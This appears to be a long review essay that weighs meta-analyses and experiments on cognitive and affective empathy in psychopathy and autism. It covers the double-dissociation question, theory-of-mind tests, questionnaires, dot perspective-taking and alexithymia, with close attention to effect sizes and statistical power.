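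Gillespie and colleagues did find an extra deficit when they asked 55 healthy adults to watch a short film and judge what the characters were thinking and feeling. People with more psychopathic traits made more mistakes about thoughts, but only if their autistic traits were around average or higher. The mistakes about thoughts and intentions also bear on an argument by Lockwood and colleagues, who noted that all the studies linking psychopathic traits to poor perspective-taking had used emotional material, so the problem might lie in processing emotion. However, the sample was small for a model with six terms, and the extra deficit was only modestly significant (p = 0.03).

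Findings on affective empathy conflict. In Pasalich and colleagues' sample, children with high levels of both callous-unemotional and autistic traits had the most pronounced deficits, although the added effect of having both was only marginally significant. Pijper and colleagues found the opposite in 49 boys aged 7 to 12 with conduct or oppositional disorders. Callous-unemotional traits were associated with less sadness in response to other people's sadness, but this association was weaker in boys with more autistic traits. Maguire and colleagues suggest that the boys' greater age, the absence of girls or the different measures could explain the discrepancy. They conclude that the evidence is too mixed to clearly describe people with both conditions.

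Maguire and colleagues judge that the adult studies support the standard view and that the studies of callous children are inconsistent. But the adults were mostly students or members of the public with varying levels of the traits, and only three of the 14 adult studies used the PCL-R. One was Soderstrom and colleagues' study of ratings, and the other two were brain-imaging studies, each comparing 19 violent offenders high in psychopathy with 20 autistic men. The review therefore contains no study that gave adults with clinically assessed psychopathy and autistic adults the same behavioural tests of cognitive and affective empathy.

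## Tests and questionnaires in psychopathy

Most research on empathy in psychopathy leaves out autism and compares people who score high and low on a psychopathy measure. These studies cannot establish a double dissociation, but they cover thousands of people, including many prisoners whom clinicians rated on the PCL-R. They can test the standard view of psychopathy, which is that cognitive empathy is intact and affective empathy is blunted.

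### Is cognitive empathy intact?

The belief that cognitive empathy is intact in psychopathy goes back to a few small British studies, which *No feelings for me, no feelings for you* (Burghart and Mier, 2022) still cites in its support. In 1996, Blair and colleagues asked 25 people with psychopathy and 25 without it to infer what characters in short stories were thinking. In 2003, Richell and colleagues gave the Reading the Mind in the Eyes test to groups of 19 and 18. Neither study found an impairment in the people with psychopathy.

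In 2004, Dolan and Fullam used stories about a faux pas, in which someone says something hurtful without realising it. For example, a guest might tell her host that the curtains are hideous, unaware that the host has just bought them. Offenders with psychopathy recognised and understood the faux pas as well as the comparison group, but they were worse at understanding how the hurt character felt.

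These studies were too small to show that any ability was intact. With 25 people in each group, a study would detect a true deficit of half a standard deviation only about 40% of the time.

Song, Jones and colleagues (2023), in *Psychopathic traits and theory of mind task performance*, pooled 142 results from 42 studies, including the three early ones, with 7,463 people in total. They included only tests with right and wrong answers, and excluded tests of naming basic facial expressions. People with more psychopathic traits did slightly worse, with a correlation of −0.126 (95 per cent confidence interval −0.168 to −0.083).

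A correlation of this size is easy to miss in everyday life. Suppose we split people into upper and lower halves on both psychopathic traits and theory of mind. Of every 100 people in the upper half for psychopathic traits, about 54 would be in the lower half for theory of mind, compared with 50 if the two were unrelated. The correlation is equivalent to a difference of about a quarter of a standard deviation between two groups of equal size. Song and colleagues cite larger correlations for attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (0.21), major depression (0.28) and schizophrenia (about 0.5).

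A deficit this small also explains why the early studies found no deficit. Song and colleagues calculate that a study needs about 388 participants to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting it, and that the median study in their review had about a 22 per cent chance. Blair's study of 50 people had about a one in seven chance.

The choice of test made little difference to the correlation. Despite the doubts about the Eyes test, its pooled correlation (−0.134) was close to that of the other tests (−0.122). Song and colleagues also applied a stricter definition, under which a test must require participants to represent a mental state and distinguish it from their own. False-belief stories meet this definition, but the animated triangles in Jones and colleagues' study do not. The correlation was −0.112 for tests that met the definition and −0.135 for those that did not, a difference that was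 not significant.

In the pooled data, the correlation was −0.146 for tests about thoughts and beliefs and −0.118 for tests about feelings, and the difference was again not significant. This does not support the view, suggested by Dolan and Fullam's results, that people with psychopathy understand thoughts well and feelings poorly. It also does not support the similar argument by Lockwood and colleagues, who attributed poor perspective-taking to the emotional material in earlier studies.

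A common argument for intact cognitive empathy in psychopathy is that people with psychopathy are good at manipulating others, and so must be good at reading them. Song and colleagues doubt the premise, suggesting that much of this manipulation is shallow and that people high in psychopathy may flatter and deceive based on assumptions about what others think. A con man can tell everyone the same sad story and need only a few people to believe it, so a reputation for charm is weak evidence of skill. None of the pooled studies measured how often manipulation succeeds, so the argument remains open.

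The small deficit may come from something other than psychopathy, such as lower verbal ability, which would reduce scores on most of these tests. The results also varied far more between studies than chance would explain, so −0.126 is an average of quite different findings. Brook and Kosson, for example, studied 103 men and reported poorer cognitive empathy in psychopathic offenders.

### Psychopathy compared with antisocial behaviour

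Campos, Pasion and colleagues (2022), in *Refining the link between psychopathy, antisocial behavior, and empathy*, combined 477 records covering 142,692 people and a wider range of empathy measures. They analysed samples high in psychopathy separately from groups defined by antisocial behaviour. They measured the deficit with Hedges' g, the difference between two group averages in standard deviations, corrected for small samples.

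The last two columns of the table convert g into measures of how much the two groups' scores overlap, assuming that both sets of scores follow bell curves of the same width. "Overlap" is the share of the two curves that coincides. The final column gives the chance that a random person from the comparison group scores higher than a random person from the other group, where 50 per cent means no difference.

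| Group and component | g | Overlap | Comparison person scores higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychopathy, affective empathy | −0.40 | 84% | 61% |
| Psychopathy, cognitive empathy | −0.22 | 91% | 56% |
| Antisocial, affective empathy | −0.11 | 96% | 53% |
| Antisocial, cognitive empathy | −0.43 | 83% | 62% |

The cognitive deficit in psychopathy is close to the quarter of a standard deviation that Song and colleagues' result implies. It is smaller than the affective deficit, as the standard view predicts, but not zero, so the pattern is at best what Shallice calls a trend dissociation.

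The pattern is reversed in antisocial groups, which complicates the choice of comparison group. Most people with high PCL-R scores have a history of antisocial behaviour. If researchers compare them with people who have no such history, a cognitive deficit may reflect factors common to antisocial people in general rather than psychopathy. Comparing them with other prisoners could hide a real deficit, because those prisoners may have low cognitive empathy themselves. Many of the adolescents with behavioural difficulties in Vilas and colleagues' study may have been antisocial without being psychopathic, which may help explain why they were the least accurate at tracking a speaker's feelings.

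Psychopathy and antisocial behaviour appear to show a double dissociation here, but this again comes from comparing separate studies, and some people would qualify for both groups.

### Ability and habit

All the tests described so far tell participants to think about someone else's mind. *Psychopaths fail to automatically take the perspective of others* (Drayton, Santos and Baskin-Sommers, 2018) examines whether offenders take another person's perspective without being told to.

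They used the dot perspective-taking task, which Samson and colleagues introduced in 2010. It works as follows:

1. The participant learns whose view matters on this trial, their own or that of a cartoon figure (the avatar), and sees a number.
2. A picture appears of the avatar standing in a room with dots on the walls. The avatar faces one wall and cannot see dots behind it.
3. The participant answers as quickly as possible whether the number matches what the relevant person can see.

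On some trials, the participant and the avatar see the same number of dots. On others, one dot is behind the avatar, so the participant sees two dots and the avatar sees one.

People are slower to judge the avatar's view when the counts differ because their own view interferes, an effect called egocentric interference. They are also slower to judge their own view when the counts differ, even though the avatar is irrelevant. Researchers take this second effect, altercentric interference, as a sign that people register the avatar's view automatically. If a participant reports her own count in 600 milliseconds when the avatar sees the same number of dots and in 650 milliseconds when it sees fewer, her altercentric interference is 50 milliseconds.

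Drayton and colleagues gave offenders a task in which they reported either what they saw or what an avatar saw. Offenders high in psychopathy showed the usual egocentric interference, meaning that their own view interfered with their judgments of the avatar's, according to Hot Air's *How psychopaths see the world* (2018), which reposts a report from The Atlantic. But Drayton and colleagues found that the avatar's view interfered less with these offenders' judgments of their own view. They were still accurate when asked what the avatar saw. Baskin-Sommers told Medical Xpress (2018) that people with psychopathy seem able to consider others' thoughts, but only when this serves a specific goal.

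If this is right, "intact" is ambiguous. Ruth, who knew why her colleague was crying, might be able to work out the cause whenever somebody asks her, but in an ordinary week walk past her colleague's desk without wondering what is wrong. She would pass every theory-of-mind test in Song and colleagues' review and still have poor cognitive empathy in daily life.

The distinction between ability and habit could also explain part of the gap between tests and questionnaires. The IRI's perspective-taking items concern how often people try to see another point of view. In Burghart and Mier's meta-analysis, psychopathy correlated at −0.22 with this scale, compared with −0.126 for the theory-of-mind tests. People high in psychopathy may be accurately reporting that they seldom take another person's perspective, even if they can do it on request.

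The dot result could also have a less social explanation. The avatar's body points towards one wall, as an arrow would, and this alone might draw attention to the dots on that side. Burghart and Mier describe a theory that people with psychopathy have an unusually narrow "attention bottleneck" and so ignore information irrelevant to their current goal. If so, the avatar would distract them less even if they had no particular difficulty understanding other minds. Comparing the avatar with an actual arrow would help to separate the two explanations.

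The task is also simple. *Spontaneous Perspective-Taking and Psychopathic Traits* describes it as measuring unconscious visual tracking of where people and objects are, a foundation for more complex reasoning about what others know. Registering that someone can see one dot is much simpler than realising that they are humiliated. The study gives a reason to distinguish ability from habit, but it does not show how often people with psychopathy fail to think about others' feelings.

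### Is affective empathy blunted?

In Campos and colleagues' analysis, affective empathy in the psychopathy samples was 0.40 standard deviations below the comparison group's average, conventionally a small to moderate deficit. About a third of the people in those samples would still score above that average, so affective empathy tends to be blunted in psychopathy, but it would be wrong to call it absent in most of them.

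Burghart and Mier used only two questionnaires, the IRI for empathy and the Toronto Alexithymia Scale, to avoid mixing different definitions. They pooled 716 results from 87 samples totaling 15,016 adults. Psychopathy correlated at −0.29 with empathic concern, −0.14 with personal distress, and −0.04 with fantasy (not significant). Of every 100 people in the upper half for psychopathy, about 59 would be in the lower half for empathic concern and about 57 in the lower half for perspective taking. The confidence intervals for concern (−0.35 to −0.22) and perspective taking (−0.27 to −0.17) overlap, so the IRI provides little support for a selective deficit.

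Burghart and Mier treat empathic concern as the IRI's closest measure of affective empathy. On the stricter definition of affective empathy, their result shows that people high in psychopathy report caring less, but not whether they also feel less. Brazil and colleagues' survey of students suggested that caring is more important than feeling.

The newest of these meta-analyses, *Cold hearts and dark minds* (Shukla and Upadhyay, 2025), relies on questionnaires that separate cognitive from affective empathy more directly. It reviewed 14 non-clinical studies of the "Dark Triad" of narcissism, Machiavellianism (a cynical, manipulative approach to other people) and psychopathy. Psychopathy correlated at −0.347 with affective empathy and −0.229 with cognitive empathy.

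Shukla and Upadhyay also give prediction intervals, which estimate where the true correlation would lie in a new study. For affective empathy the interval ran from −0.61 to −0.09, so a new study should almost always find a deficit, though possibly a tiny one. For cognitive empathy it ran from −0.64 to 0.18, so some populations could have a large deficit and others none. These figures should be treated with some caution because the paper gives the same range of individual correlations for both components, which may be a copying error.

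Burghart and Mier accept that the overlap in content between psychopathy and empathy questionnaires may have inflated their correlations, but give three reasons why it cannot explain all of them:

- Psychopathy questionnaires contain few items about perspective taking or personal distress, yet scores still correlate with both.
- Aspects of psychopathy that have no obvious overlap with the IRI, such as boldness and disinhibition, also correlate with it.
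- Studies that measured affective empathy with a task, and so had no shared items, found a negative correlation too.

The second reason is weaker than it looks, because boldness and disinhibition correlate only weakly with empathic concern (−0.14 and −0.17). The third is more persuasive, but its task was the Multifaceted Empathy Test, on which a person who likes to seem tough can still give low ratings.

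Utanğaç and Lander show how much the instrument matters for each component. They controlled for age and gender and correlated total psychopathy scores with a questionnaire and with the Multifaceted Empathy Test:

| Correlation with psychopathic traits | Questionnaire | Multifaceted Empathy Test |
|---|---|---|
| Affective empathy | −0.39 | −0.35 |
| Cognitive empathy | −0.55 | −0.04 |

The affective correlation hardly changed, while the cognitive one almost disappeared. On the questionnaire alone, people with more psychopathic traits have a larger cognitive deficit than affective deficit, the reverse of the standard view. But self-reported cognitive empathy correlated at −0.75 with the psychopathy subscale on understanding other people's emotions, and did not correlate significantly with test performance (−0.06). In ordinary adults, then, the affective deficit is more robust than the cognitive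 one.

Alexithymia, or difficulty identifying and describing one's own feelings, is another possible explanation of low affective scores. In Burghart and Mier's analysis, people higher in psychopathy had somewhat more of this difficulty (the correlation with the total score was 0.21). Lockwood and colleagues found that alexithymia did not account for weaker responses to faces, but Burghart and Mier note that few studies have measured psychopathy, empathy and alexithymia together.

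### The case against any deficit

The most direct challenge to the claim that psychopathic people lack empathy is *Do Psychopathic Persons Lack Empathy?* (Larsen, McLaren and colleagues, 2025). It reviewed 66 studies, published between 1980 and 2023, of 5,711 people assessed with a version of the Psychopathy Checklist (PCL). The studies assessed empathy, mostly with questionnaires, or tested emotion recognition. Of the 1,672 effects they reported, 182 (10.89 per cent) were statistically significant. Larsen and colleagues concluded that there is little evidence that people with high PCL scores lack empathy.

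Larsen and colleagues had good reasons not to calculate a pooled average. More than a third of the studies omitted statistics that a meta-analysis needs, and the studies left out more than a fifth of their test results entirely. They estimated that about half of the results would be missing or would have to be filled in from incomplete information. If researchers tend to leave out disappointing results, an average of the rest would exaggerate the deficit.

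Counting significant results avoids filling in missing numbers, but it discards the size of each effect. A study in which psychopathic offenders score half a standard deviation lower, with p = 0.06, counts the same as one in which the groups are identical. This mistakenly treats "not significant" as "no difference" in 1,490 cases.

The studies were small, averaging about 87 participants. If every test had a true correlation of −0.126, the value that Song and colleagues found for theory of mind, a study of this size would obtain a significant result only about 21 per cent of the time. Nearly four-fifths of the results would be non-significant even though every deficit was real.

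Still, 11 per cent is well below 21 per cent. If all the deficits were as large as the 0.40 standard deviations that Campos and colleagues found for affective empathy, about 45 per cent of results should be significant, so 11 per cent is hard to reconcile with a moderate deficit on nearly every test. But it is also about twice the 5 per cent expected if there were no true differences and no selective reporting. A moderate deficit on about 15 per cent of the tests, or a small one on just over a third, would produce roughly 11 per cent.

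This would be unsurprising, because many of the effects may concern abilities that nobody expected to be impaired. Blair's account predicts difficulty recognizing fearful and sad faces but not happy ones. A researcher who tests recognition of six emotions and relates each to the PCL-R total score and the four facet scores obtains 30 results, most of which provide little evidence about whether psychopathic people share others' distress.

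Results within a study are also not independent. The 66 studies contributed an average of 25 effects each, and effects measured in the same people tend to be correlated. In a hypothetical case, one researcher tests 300 offenders once and finds a clear deficit, while another tests 40 offenders in 30 ways and gets two significant results. Together, 28 of the 31 results (90 per cent) are null, although the more informative study found a deficit.

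Larsen and colleagues' comparison of larger and smaller studies deserves more weight. A real deficit should be significant more often in studies with high statistical power, but they found a higher rate of null results in high-powered studies (89.29 per cent) than in low-powered ones (81.45 per cent). This suggests that many positive results from small studies are due to chance or flexible analysis. A small deficit could still exist, since a study with enough power to detect a large deficit can miss a small one.

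The missing results also weaken the meta-analyses that pooled results. In studies that used clinicians' ratings of psychopathy, Song and colleagues found a correlation of −0.123 and no clear sign of publication bias. But if half of all results were missing and averaged zero, the true correlation would be roughly −0.06, so a small deficit could become negligible. Larsen and colleagues could have reported similar bounds instead of relying on the count.

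Larsen and colleagues included no bodily measures, such as skin conductance or brain imaging, so their evidence on affective empathy comes largely from self-report. Prisoners have reasons to present themselves as caring, and pathological lying is one of the PCL-R items. Larsen and colleagues take the gap between clinicians' ratings and test results as a sign that clinicians misjudge prisoners' empathy, but the ratings could equally be right and the questionnaires wrong. They also warn that many of the instruments have doubtful or unknown validity. This weakens the null results too, because a test that does not measure empathy cannot detect a lack of it.

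Courts and prison staff use PCL assessments in decisions about sentencing and management, but Larsen and colleagues argue that inferring a lack of empathy from a high score is not evidence-based. Even if Campos and colleagues' estimates are right, the affective empathy scores of psychopathic and comparison groups overlap by 84 per cent, so we can infer little about a prisoner's empathy from their PCL-R total.

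### How the answer changes with the measure, sample and facet

The correlation between psychopathy and performance on theory-of-mind tests hardly depends on who assesses psychopathy. Song and colleagues found a correlation of −0.123 for clinicians' ratings and −0.129 for self-reports. The correlation was −0.107 in prisons, forensic settings and psychiatric institutions, and −0.170 in the community. The institutional correlation was not significant, but its confidence interval (−0.237 to 0.023) includes the community figure, and the difference between the settings was also not significant. These data give no reason to think that prisoners with psychopathy are better or worse at inferring mental states, relative to their peers, than students with similar traits.

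The correlation between psychopathy and self-reported empathy seems to depend heavily on how psychopathy is measured. The table gives Burghart and Mier's pooled correlations for different facets. In the PCL, Factor 1 covers interpersonal and affective traits, such as lying and lack of remorse, and Factor 2 covers an impulsive and antisocial lifestyle. The other rows come from self-report questionnaires.

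| Facet of psychopathy | Empathic concern | Perspective taking |
|---|---|---|
| PCL Factor 1 | −0.02 | −0.02 |
| PCL Factor 2 | 0.02 | −0.08 |
| Meanness | −0.62 | −0.47 |
| Coldheartedness | −0.51 | −0.21 |
| Disinhibition | −0.17 | −0.30 |
| Self-centred impulsivity | −0.11 | −0.19 |
| Boldness | −0.14 | −0.04 |

Clinicians' ratings of callousness and manipulation are almost unrelated to how much concern people report, while self-rated meanness is strongly related to it. Shared wording between the questionnaires and dishonest answers from prisoners probably each explain part of this difference. But the PCL figures come from only six or seven studies, and the confidence interval for the correlation between Factor 1 and concern runs from −0.29 to 0.26. That just includes the average of −0.29 that Burghart and Mier found across all measures, so the near-zero correlation does not establish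 that the PCL works differently from other measures.

In the self-report rows, people high in meanness or coldheartedness mainly report low concern, while disinhibited and impulsive people report a greater weakness in perspective taking. This pattern resembles the contrast Campos and colleagues drew between psychopathy and antisocial behaviour. When they analysed individual facets, callous traits correlated at −0.34 to −0.46 with affective empathy and about −0.26 with cognitive empathy. Two people with the same total score may therefore have different empathy profiles, depending on whether callousness or impulsivity contributed more to that score.

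Theory-of-mind tests show this pattern only weakly. Song and colleagues found that theory-of-mind performance correlated at −0.130 with interpersonal and affective traits and at −0.112 with lifestyle and antisocial traits. The difference was statistically significant but too small to matter in practice, and its direction is contrary to the idea that callous people are especially good at reading others.

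Boldness, a facet that combines social dominance with low anxiety, is a better fit for the charming manipulator of popular accounts. Campos and colleagues found no relationship between boldness and cognitive empathy (0.03), so bold people are on average neither worse nor better than others at cognitive empathy. Researchers disagree about whether boldness is part of psychopathy, and the PCL-R does not measure it directly.

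Personal distress varies the most across psychopathic traits. In Burghart and Mier's analysis, it correlated at −0.54 with boldness and 0.20 with self-centred impulsivity, so a bold person and an impulsive one with the same total psychopathy score may respond to someone's suffering in opposite ways.

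## Tests, questionnaires and conversation studies in autism

On the standard view, autistic people have trouble working out what others feel but share those feelings normally, which is the reverse of the standard view of psychopathy. In 2009 the psychologist Adam Smith went further and proposed the empathy imbalance hypothesis, which holds that autistic people have too little cognitive empathy and too much affective empathy. If so, Daniel might leave the room because his crying colleague's distress overwhelms him, though an onlooker would probably conclude that he did not care.

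Smith's hypothesis makes two claims that need separate evidence. The first is that autistic people have stronger affective empathy than cognitive empathy. The second is that their affective empathy is stronger than non-autistic people's.

### Two early studies of the reverse pattern

In *Who Cares?*, Rogers, Dziobek and colleagues (2007) gave the IRI to 21 adults with Asperger syndrome and 21 adults of similar age and IQ. At the time, clinicians used that diagnosis for autistic people without intellectual disability or delayed language. Dziobek, Rogers and colleagues (2008) gave the IRI and the Multifaceted Empathy Test to 17 adults with Asperger syndrome and 18 other adults. The IRI averages below come from *Empathy Impairment in Individuals With Autism Spectrum Conditions From a Multidimensional Perspective*, a meta-analysis by Song, Nie and colleagues (2019), who are a different team from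 the one that pooled theory-of-mind tests in psychopathy. Each IRI subscale runs from 0 to 28.

| IRI subscale | 2007: autistic | 2007: comparison | 2008: autistic | 2008: comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perspective taking | 10.5 | 18.9 | 11.1 | 18.9 |
| Empathic concern | 16.9 | 20.0 | 16.0 | 19.7 |
| Personal distress | 15.8 | 9.6 | 17.4 | 9.1 |

In both studies, the autistic adults reported much less perspective taking and much more personal distress. In the 2007 study, they also averaged 3.1 points lower on empathic concern, or about 0.55 standard deviations. With 21 people in each group, this gap was not significant (p is about 0.08), and the study reported no group difference. The gap's 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about zero to 1.2 standard deviations, so the study could not distinguish intact concern from a large deficit.

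The 2008 study added the Multifaceted Empathy Test, on which the autistic adults were about 0.7 standard deviations worse at choosing the word that described the person in a photograph. When they rated how strongly they empathised with that person, they averaged 6.3 out of 9, against 6.2 in the comparison group. This looks like a clean dissociation, although with groups this small the true difference in ratings could be more than half a standard deviation in either direction. The same autistic adults also scored about 0.7 standard deviations lower on the IRI's concern scale, a deficit as large as the one on the cognitive test, so the dissociation depends on trusting the photograph ratings over the questionnaire.

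### What the pooled studies show

Song, Nie and colleagues combined 51 studies of 2,095 autistic people and 2,869 others. They separated questionnaires from tasks, and divided empathy into cognitive empathy, empathic concern and "empathic accuracy". They use the last term for sharing another person's emotion, but most researchers use it for how well a viewer tracks a speaker's feelings. The table gives the differences between the groups, in standard deviations, with 95 per cent confidence intervals. Positive numbers mean that autistic people scored lower.

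| Component | Questionnaires | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive empathy | 1.03 (0.86 to 1.20) | 0.62 (0.47 to 0.77) |
| Empathic concern | 0.51 (0.36 to 0.66) | 0.43 (0.17 to 0.69) |
| Sharing of emotion | −0.60 (−0.84 to −0.36) | 0.22 (−0.10 to 0.55) |

Of the 17 results behind the −0.60, 15 come from the IRI's personal distress scale. The other two come from questionnaires with a scale for affective empathy itself. One showed no difference, and on the other autistic people scored about half a standard deviation lower. The −0.60 is therefore weaker support than it seems for Smith's claim of excess and for Song, Nie and colleagues' description of autistic people as superior on this component.

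Song, Nie and colleagues defend using the distress scale by arguing that people who share a sufferer's emotion usually feel it as distress. Even if they do, an anxious person can agree with several of the scale's items without sharing anyone's feelings, because those items are about losing control in an emergency. *Distinct empathy profiles in autism and social anxiety* (2025) found that autistic and socially anxious people both reported more personal distress than a comparison group. Anxiety is common in autism, so it could explain much of the −0.60.

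Results from the tasks that measured sharing varied widely, from 2.6 standard deviations in the autistic group's favour to 2.0 against it, so the average of 0.22 describes few of these studies well. Its confidence interval is probably too narrow, because the analysis treated several results from the same participants as independent.

The deficit in concern depends on who judges it. In three studies, teenagers and adults rated their own concern for people in photographs or film scenes, and the autistic groups averaged slightly higher than the comparison groups. The largest deficits appeared in studies of children who averaged about six and nine years old, and several others in studies where researchers watched how toddlers responded to someone in distress. An observer sees only what a child expresses, so a child who stares at the floor may score as unconcerned even if he feels concern.

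Autistic people show a deficit in cognitive empathy on both tests and questionnaires, but it is larger on questionnaires. Studies of psychopathy found a similar gap, and part of the gap in autism may also arise because tests measure ability while questionnaires measure habit. Autistic adults have also often been told that they cannot read people, which may lower their self-ratings. In the 2025 comparison with social anxiety, the autistic group reported less perspective taking than the comparison group but did no worse on the Reading the Mind in the Eyes test.

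Fatima and Babu (2023), in *Cognitive and Affective Empathy in Autism Spectrum Disorders*, pooled 35 studies and divided empathy into only two components. Autistic people scored 1.26 standard deviations lower on cognitive empathy and 0.58 lower on affective empathy, and the cognitive figure varied with the type of measure. The affective deficit is close to the 0.51 deficit in concern from the 2019 analysis, even though the two analyses appear to contradict each other. The 2019 analysis also found an excess of 0.60 in distress. Affective empathy therefore looks intact if researchers combine concern and distress, because the two results almost cancel out, but impaired if they count only concern. *Differential roles of alexithymia components in linking autistic traits to personal distress* suggests the same explanation for the conflicting findings on emotional empathy.

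A newer meta-analysis by Cusson, Meilleur and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical Psychology Review*, may lead to a different conclusion, but popular accounts of it are inconsistent. *The Autism and Empathy Myth*, which appears to describe this paper, gives the number of studies as 226 and reports that the affective difference was smaller than the cognitive one and was not significant in the best studies. Autism Answers Back's *The Empathy Deficit Isn’t Ours*, an unsigned blog post, gives the number as "40+" and claims that autistic people reported as much concern and emotional resonance as others. If the affective difference is smaller in better studies, the 0.58 partly reflects poor measurement, and the standard view of autism is better supported. A non-significant result in a smaller set of studies would still not show that the difference is zero.

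PsyPost's *The extreme male brain theory of autism applies more strongly to females* describes a meta-analysis of 34 studies with 1,234,560 participants. The meta-analysis measured empathy with the Empathy Quotient, which gives a single score, so even a sample this large cannot show whether cognitive or affective empathy is low.

### A test without faces or voices

Many tasks require participants to read a face before they can respond to it, so someone who misreads a sad face may seem not to share the sadness. Kimmig, Burger and colleagues (2024), in *Impairment of affective and cognitive empathy in high functioning autism*, avoided this problem by using written descriptions of situations that evoke emotions such as pride, gratitude, shame and fear. They tested 34 autistic adults and 33 others, matched for age, sex, education and verbal IQ. Participants gave three kinds of rating, all from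 unpleasant to pleasant:

- how a friend or a stranger would feel in the situation (cognitive empathy);
- how they themselves felt when they imagined that person in it (affective empathy);
- how they would feel if it happened to them (emotional reactivity).

A separate group of 82 non-autistic people had already rated the situations. Each participant's score was the standardised slope from a regression of their ratings on this group's averages. With only one predictor, this slope is the correlation between the two sets of ratings, so someone whose ratings rose and fell exactly with the group's averages would score 1.

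Kimmig and colleagues found that the autistic group scored lower on both kinds of empathy. A randomly chosen comparison participant would outscore a randomly chosen autistic one about 65 per cent of the time on cognitive empathy and 67 per cent on affective empathy. The gap between cognitive and affective empathy did not differ significantly between the groups (p = 0.058), so there was no clear sign of a selective deficit. The group difference was similar for friends and strangers, which does not support the suggestion from some earlier studies that autistic people share the feelings of friends but not of strangers.

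The scores measure agreement with non-autistic people, which is not quite the same as empathy. An autistic woman who knows that her autistic friend dreads surprise parties would lose points for saying so. Kimmig and colleagues rescored the task using the autistic group's averages, and the group differences largely remained, especially for affective empathy. Correlations also ignore intensity, so someone who feels everything twice as strongly as the norm gets the same score as someone who matches it. When the researchers used unstandardised slopes, which reflect intensity, the differences were smaller, and they were not significant when the averages came from the autistic group. None of these analyses showed more affective empathy in the autistic group.

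The largest difference was in emotional reactivity, where a comparison participant would score higher than an autistic one 79 per cent of the time. Once Kimmig and colleagues took reactivity into account, the group differences in both kinds of empathy nearly disappeared. They infer that autistic people have trouble with empathy partly because they respond differently to emotional situations of their own. This is plausible, since people often work out how others feel by imagining themselves in the same position. However, all three scores come from ratings of similar situations against the same norms, so a participant who used the rating scale erratically would do badly on all of them, which would produce the same result even if reactivity had no effect on empathy.

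This test balances pleasant and unpleasant situations, which is a strength because most tests of affective empathy concentrate on suffering. *Multifaceted empathy differences in children and adults with autism*, a study of 184 people, 83 of them autistic, found that emotional resonance depended on whether the emotion was positive or negative. A test that shows only people in pain could miss this difference.

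### Psychopathy and autism in one table

The next table compares the 2022 figures for psychopathy from Campos and colleagues with the 2023 figures for autism. It gives each group's deficit in standard deviations. The percentages in brackets are the chance that a random person from the comparison group scores higher than a random person from the psychopathy or autism group.

| Group | Cognitive deficit | Affective deficit |
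|---|---|---|
| Psychopathy (Campos and colleagues) | 0.22 (56%) | 0.40 (61%) |
| Autism (Fatima and Babu) | 1.26 (81%) | 0.58 (66%) |

Each group's weaker component is the one the standard view predicts. A crossover would also require the psychopathy group to do worse than the autism group on affective empathy, but it does slightly better. At face value, the table shows the autism group lower on both components.

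The crossover appears if we replace 0.58 with the 2019 result for sharing emotion in tasks. The affective deficit is then 0.22 in autism and 0.40 in psychopathy. But the confidence interval for the autism figure runs from −0.10 to 0.55, which includes 0.40, so we cannot tell from the pooled data which group shares other people's feelings less.

The comparison is rough for other reasons too. Clinicians diagnose autism partly from difficulties in social interaction, so the diagnosis selects people who are likely to do badly on tests of social understanding. Autism studies usually compare autistic people with the general population, while some psychopathy studies compare psychopathic prisoners with other prisoners, which can hide a deficit. Many of the autism studies tested children. Self-reports may also err in opposite directions, because prisoners may exaggerate their concern for others and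 autistic people may underrate how well they understand people.

### Imbalance and excess

Autistic people have, on average, a larger deficit in cognitive than in affective empathy, so most should have some imbalance towards affective empathy. Shalev, Warrier and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Reexamining empathy in autism* with 1,905 autistic and 3,009 non-autistic people. They used response-surface analysis, which Georgiou and colleagues later applied to children. Both the overall level of empathy and the imbalance helped predict who had an autism diagnosis. People whose affective empathy exceeded their cognitive empathy were more likely to have a diagnosis and had more social autistic traits. People with the opposite imbalance had more non-social autistic traits, such as a fascination with patterns.

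These results come from nearly 5,000 participants, so they are unlikely to be due to chance. They support Smith's claim that the two kinds of empathy are out of balance, but they do not establish an excess of affective empathy. Someone 1.26 standard deviations below average on cognitive empathy and 0.58 below on affective empathy has an imbalance of 0.68 towards affective empathy, but still shares others' feelings less than the average person.

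The imbalance is also hard to measure in one person. Behaviorist Book Club, a website for behaviour analysts, advises clinicians to subtract a client's cognitive score from the emotional score and to pick out those with the largest gaps for extra training in perspective taking. The reliability of such a difference, when both scales have the same spread, is

(r − c) / (1 − c)

where r is the average reliability of the two scales and c is the correlation between them. If r is 0.80 and c is 0.50, the difference has a reliability of only 0.60, so 40 per cent of the variation in clients' gaps is measurement error. The 2025 study of social anxiety proposed a different index, the ratio of personal distress to empathic concern, with a cut-off of 0.83 to distinguish autistic from socially anxious people. The averages in the 2007 study give ratios of 0.93 for the autistic adults and 0.48 for the comparison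 group. This ratio may be useful in diagnosis, but it does not measure cognitive empathy at all.

The best evidence for excess empathy in autism comes from autistic people's own accounts. The Autism Answers Back post describes people so overwhelmed by others' grief that they shut down or withdraw, then cry alone over a friend's pain hours later. Simply Psychology's *Autistic People Often View Their Own Empathy Differently* covers a 2025 study in which Campbell-Templeton, Branney and Mitchell asked autistic people how they see their own capacity for empathy. The article notes that many describe deep sensitivity and care.

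Such accounts are good evidence that some autistic people feel too much and that other people misread their withdrawal as coldness. They are weak evidence of how common this is, since people with striking experiences are more likely to write about them. They are compatible with the group averages because autistic people vary a great deal, and a group with a low average can still include many people at the high end. In the 2007 study, the standard deviation for concern was 6.5 in the autistic group and 4.7 in the comparison group.

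### Alexithymia

One reason for this variation may be alexithymia. A meta-analysis by Kinnaird, Stewart and Tchanturia (2019) put its prevalence at about 50 per cent in autistic people and 5 per cent in others. If alexithymia lowered affective empathy scores by one standard deviation and autism itself had no effect, the autistic group's average would fall by 0.50 standard deviations and the comparison group's by 0.05, leaving a gap of 0.45. That is most of the 0.58 gap in the 2023 meta-analysis, even though autistic people without alexithymia would share feelings as much as non-autistic people without it.

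In *Empathic brain responses in insula are modulated by levels of alexithymia but not autism*, Bird and colleagues (2010) tested this explanation with 18 autistic adults and 18 others. While each participant lay in a brain scanner, someone close to them sat nearby and received painful stimulation to the hand. A signal told the participant when this was happening, so they didn't have to read a face. Participants with more alexithymia had a weaker response in the left anterior insula, a region active both when people feel pain and when they know someone else is in pain. This held in both groups, and the groups did not differ once the researchers accounted for alexithymia.

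With 18 people in each group, the study had about a 30% chance of detecting a true difference of half a standard deviation. Its finding that alexithymia was linked to a weaker response is therefore stronger evidence than its failure to find a difference between the groups. Lockwood and colleagues also found that alexithymic traits, but not autistic traits, were linked to weaker responses to emotional faces.

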